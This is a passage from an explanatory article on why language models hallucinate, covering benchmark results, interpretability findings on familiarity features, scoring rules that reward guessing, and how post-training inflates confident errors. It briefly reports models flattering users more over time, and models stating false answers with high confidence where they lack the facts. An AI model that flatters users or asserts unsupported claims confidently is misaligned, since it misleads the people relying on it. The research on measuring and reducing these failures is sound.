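The two middle Claude models show how a more accurate model can have a higher hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model it had tested up to that September. Compared with Fable 5, it gave 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions and about 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed the same. Its hallucination rate rose by nine percentage points. About 5.5 of those points came from the extra wrong answers. The other 3.5 came from the extra right answers, which shrink the rate's denominator, so the same number of errors makes up a larger share.

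The latest results are on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, at 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a program that declined every question would score 0%.

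Fable 5.2 gets about one hard question in eight wrong. The 57% rate covers only the questions it lacks the answer to, where it is somewhat more likely to give a false answer than to decline. The Gemini results show that models near the frontier can avoid this.

### Invented sources and misreported ones

The newest models hardly ever invent references, according to a Stanford study by Owen Queen and a colleague. Губайловский described the study for Russian readers in November 2026 in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Queen's team chose 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the quirks had practically vanished, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them. Three had become stronger, including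 the tendency to flatter the user.

*HalluHard* reports much worse results. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines or programming, and a second model then asks two follow-up questions. Outside the programming tasks, the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge looks up the source and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source can't be found or doesn't support it. Across the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2, set to reason first, had rates of 53.8% and 38.2%.

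Most of these failures involved real sources. In one example, a claim correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time. For the research questions, *HalluHard* reports the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Reference fails | Source does not support the claim |
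|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated bad references but left many unsupported claims. *HalluHard* suggests that this may reflect how often each kind of information appears online. Many pages repeat a paper's title, but its details may appear only in the paper itself. This explanation fits the evidence on frequency and recall, though nobody counted how often the details appear in the training text. Search also fell short because the models often couldn't open the PDF files they found. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, since the judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

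The two studies are compatible, because a model can stop inventing papers and still misreport what real papers contain. The Stanford team also tested newer models and reused well-known prompts, and developers may have trained specifically against the failures those prompts exposed. *HalluHard* uses obscure material and requires a citation for each claim, which pushes a model to be specific where it knows little.

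In a smaller experiment, *HalluHard* compared how models handle obscure subjects and nonexistent ones. Some of its 350 short questions were about real but little-known subjects, such as artworks shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording but named artworks and papers that the researchers had made up. Models were more likely to decline the questions about invented items and more likely to answer wrongly about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that the training text contains some trace of an obscure subject, enough to prompt a model to guess.

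This seems to conflict with Dasu and colleagues' finding that large models readily give instructions for nonexistent software packages. One possible reason is that a request for installation instructions presupposes that the package exists. Another is that a name like `dotenv-vault-lite` is made entirely of familiar parts, so it may trigger the same false recognition as the name of an obscure but real painter.

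### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Researchers have found signals inside models that fit this explanation. A model represents text as a long list of numbers, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder can break that list into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this tool on Google's Gemma 2 models as they processed the names of films, cities, songs and athletes. Some features responded to names the model could recall facts about, while others responded to names it couldn't.

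When they then strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat model refused questions about people it knew, and when they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about people it didn't know. This is better evidence than a correlation, because only the feature changed. They had found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, so chat training had apparently made use of a signal that pretraining had already produced.

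Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The model refused by default because a group of "can't answer" features became active whenever a user asked a question. Features for familiar names suppressed this group. The model therefore answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but refused when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. The researchers then activated the familiar-name features artificially, and the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

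The mechanism fails when a model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The process might run as follows:

1. Karpathy's name appears often in the training text, so the familiarity features respond strongly.
2. They suppress the default refusal, although the question concerns his papers, which the model may not have learned.
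3. The model must now produce a title, and its next-token predictions favour a famous one from the same field.

The signal reflects how familiar a name is, but the model needs one that reflects whether it has learned the specific fact. The two match for most questions, since people who appear often in the text also have well-documented lives. They don't match when the question is about an obscure detail of a familiar subject.

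Greater knowledge could therefore make guessing more common. A larger model recognises more names, so it gets more questions where it recognises the name but lacks the detail. This is an inference, since both studies examined models from 2024 and neither tested whether larger models guess more often. Anthropic's team reported that its tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

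### Why a test can reward guessing

Developers could train a model to be more cautious about familiar names, but Kalai and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that developers have little reason to, because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular evaluations and found that only WildBench gave even partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

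Suppose a model is 20% sure of a date. Under right-or-nothing marking, its expected score for answering is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

while "I don't know" scores zero. Answering is the better choice, and would be even at 1% confidence. If a wrong answer costs one point, the expected score becomes

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

and the model should decline. More generally, a tester who wants answers only when the model's confidence is above some threshold t can set the penalty at t/(1 − t). At confidence q, the expected score is then

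q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is zero when q equals t and positive when q is higher. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3, and one of 90% gives a penalty of 9:

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

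OpenAI's account for general readers compares two of its models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy alone, but 47 points lower if each wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds.

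Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, testers might tell the model that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The model then doesn't have to guess how cautious to be. Testers can also ask the same question with different penalties to see whether the model adjusts. According to the table, a model that is 60% sure should answer when an error loses one point and decline when it loses three.

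Kalai and colleagues want such rules added to the most prominent existing tests. They think an extra benchmark for hallucination would do little if developers still advertise scores on tests that reward guessing.

### Would different marking change the models?

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that scoring rules caused today's models to guess. Developers train models with their own rewards, which need not match public tests, and users may prefer an assistant that always has an answer. To show cause, researchers would have to train the same model under different scoring rules and compare the results.

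AA-Omniscience is a weaker test because its net score has deducted points for errors from the start. A year later, Gemini 4 rarely answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, but the most accurate models still often do. Developers can evidently reduce these errors, but a public penalty hasn't led all of them to do so. The comparison can't show whether the penalty influenced Google.

The penalty's effect also depends on what else goes into the ranking. Artificial Analysis' main index gives some credit for declining to answer, but more for answering correctly. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, makes up 5%. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of hard academic questions where only correct answers earn credit.

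Its formula can lower a very accurate model's score when the model gets one more question right. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines nine. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57.1%, and it earns 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucinations, a total of 10.04. If it then correctly answers one of the nine questions it had declined, it earns 8.00 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, which earns only 2.00. The total falls to 10.00. A fixed penalty per error, as Kalai and colleagues propose, avoids this problem.

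Stating the rule in the prompt assumes that models can follow it. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, told models to answer only when they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. Others kept giving wrong answers despite the instruction. A sentence in the prompt can change how often a model declines, but what counts as "sure" varies widely between models. A numerical penalty is clearer, though it still requires a model to estimate its own chance of being right.

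### Post-training can make wrong answers more confident

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model is less confident when it is wrong. If it assigns 95% probability to a false answer, then by its own estimate it should still answer, even with a penalty of nine points. In September 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues found in *The Alignment Paradox* that post-training makes such cases much more common.

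They compared five open base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with the chat versions made from them. Each model answered 22,267 questions from PopQA and another trivia set, TriviaQA, using greedy decoding. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.93, for instance, has a confidence of about 0.96. They called an error confident if its confidence was at least 0.95.

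After post-training, there were between 10 and 35 times as many confident errors. The published counts also show what share of all the confident answers were wrong:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Same share, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
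| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, because chat models gave confident answers more often, whether right or wrong. On this measure the increase is roughly three- to tenfold. When the base models' confidence was at least 95%, they were wrong less than 5% of the time. This supports the assumption behind Kalai and Vempala's bound, that pretraining produces calibrated models, in a test where the models wrote out answers rather than picking from a list. Accuracy also fell after post-training, by 8 to 11 percentage points.

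Chat models make more confident errors than base models, partly because of the chat format and partly because their weights have changed. Huang and colleagues tested three chat models without the chat format, using the same plain prompts as the base models. This eliminated about half of the extra confident errors for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The chat models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the changed weights also matter. But these counts don't support Huang and colleagues' claim that the weights account for most of the increase.

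Asking again often fails to expose these errors. For each confident error, the researchers drew ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7, and in 68.4% of cases the chat models repeated the same false name. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, distinguished right from wrong answers moderately well in base models, with a score of 0.78 where 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.51 in the chat models. Some of this repetition comes from the settings, because the program also used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which always selects a token whose probability is above 0.9. Even so, checking answers by repeated sampling can't reveal doubt that the probabilities no longer contain.

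To find where in the network this confidence forms, Huang and colleagues converted the network's internal numbers after each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. In Mistral 7B, the wrong answer scored barely higher than the alternatives until about the last 15% of the layers, where its lead grew to more than 4 points in the model's raw scores. A 4-point lead over another token makes the answer about 55 times as likely as that token. Confident right answers developed in much the same way, so the provisional predictions gave no early sign of which answers would be wrong.

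That result does not necessarily contradict the work on familiarity features, because the two methods measure different things. Provisional predictions show which word the network favours, and a model can register that a name is unfamiliar without favouring any particular word. Huang and colleagues also examined only answers that ended up confident, where any signal of ignorance had had no effect.

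They trace the growing lead partly to direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows, so training can keep widening the gap even when the model has no knowledge that supports the preferred answer. When they capped the gap according to the model's uncertainty, Mistral 7B made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than with the standard method and did about as well on general reasoning tests. Five methods that do not change the model's weights, including cautious prompts and asking the model to check itself, removed at most about 8% of confident errors when required to keep at least 97% of the right answers.

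These were small models, and the leading developers use more elaborate training, but OpenAI had seen a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4.

### More reasoning can mean more attempts

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose its length. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 such models, without search, on three sets of factual questions. They counted wrong answers as a share of all questions, so their figures aren't comparable with the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

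For most models, longer reasoning barely improved accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. The share of wrong answers often increased. On SimpleQA, it rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The share fell for two models, Grok 3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

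Longer reasoning changed the number of errors mostly by changing how willing the models were to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined when it reasoned less. Grok 3 mini made fewer errors with longer reasoning. Where an error disappeared, the model declined to answer in 93.1% of cases and answered correctly in the rest.

The reasoning sometimes showed a guess turning into a confident answer. At its low setting, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer a question about an award. At its high setting, it first suggested that the award was "maybe in 2005", then mentioned a CV and a list of award holders that it couldn't consult, and finally wrote that it was fairly sure of the year, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people. They also found that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through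 the reasoning at the low setting and 17.2% at the high one, which left more text in which to justify it.

Thinking longer can't give a model information it lacks. If it leads a model to guess an unknown birthday instead of declining to answer, the model will be wrong, on average, 364 times for every time it is right.

The argument doesn't cover facts that a model has stored but can't immediately recall. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered many of those. Their result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' if some reasoning helps a lot and more of it adds little, and Zhao and colleagues do note that reasoning can be better than none. *HalluHard* found the same pattern for GPT-5.2 on legal questions, where its hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. In the short test of obscure and invented items, GPT-5.2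 also declined more often when it reasoned first, while DeepSeek's model tended to decline less often. How a model has learned to respond when it is uncertain seems to matter more than how long it reasons.

### What belongs to pretraining and what to later training

The gaps in a model's knowledge come from pretraining. Even when all the training text is true, models have gaps where facts follow no pattern, and true examples alone don't show which statements that could fill those gaps are false. But base models also learn much of what they would need to recognise the gaps. Huang and colleagues' base models were rarely wrong when their confidence was high, and Gemma had familiarity features before it was trained to chat.

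Later training affects how a model uses these signals, and can make it more or less likely to answer when it doesn't know. Teaching a model facts it doesn't know encourages it to answer anyway, and preference training can raise its confidence in false answers. Yet the later stages of OLMo 3's post-training made it decline to answer far more often, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal must also have come from post-training, since a base model just continues the text. Gemini 4 has a hallucination rate of 4%, while Fable 5.2's is about 57%. This difference probably reflects choices made in post-training, because both models certainly have gaps in what they know, but outsiders can't confirm this without access to the base models.

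Post-training is harder when pretraining has left only a misleading signal of what the model has learned. If a name appears often enough to be familiar, but never with the detail a user wants, it produces a signal much like that of a subject the model has learned about. Training the model to decline more questions about such names would prevent some false answers, but it would also suppress correct ones unless the model can learn to detect whether it has the particular fact.
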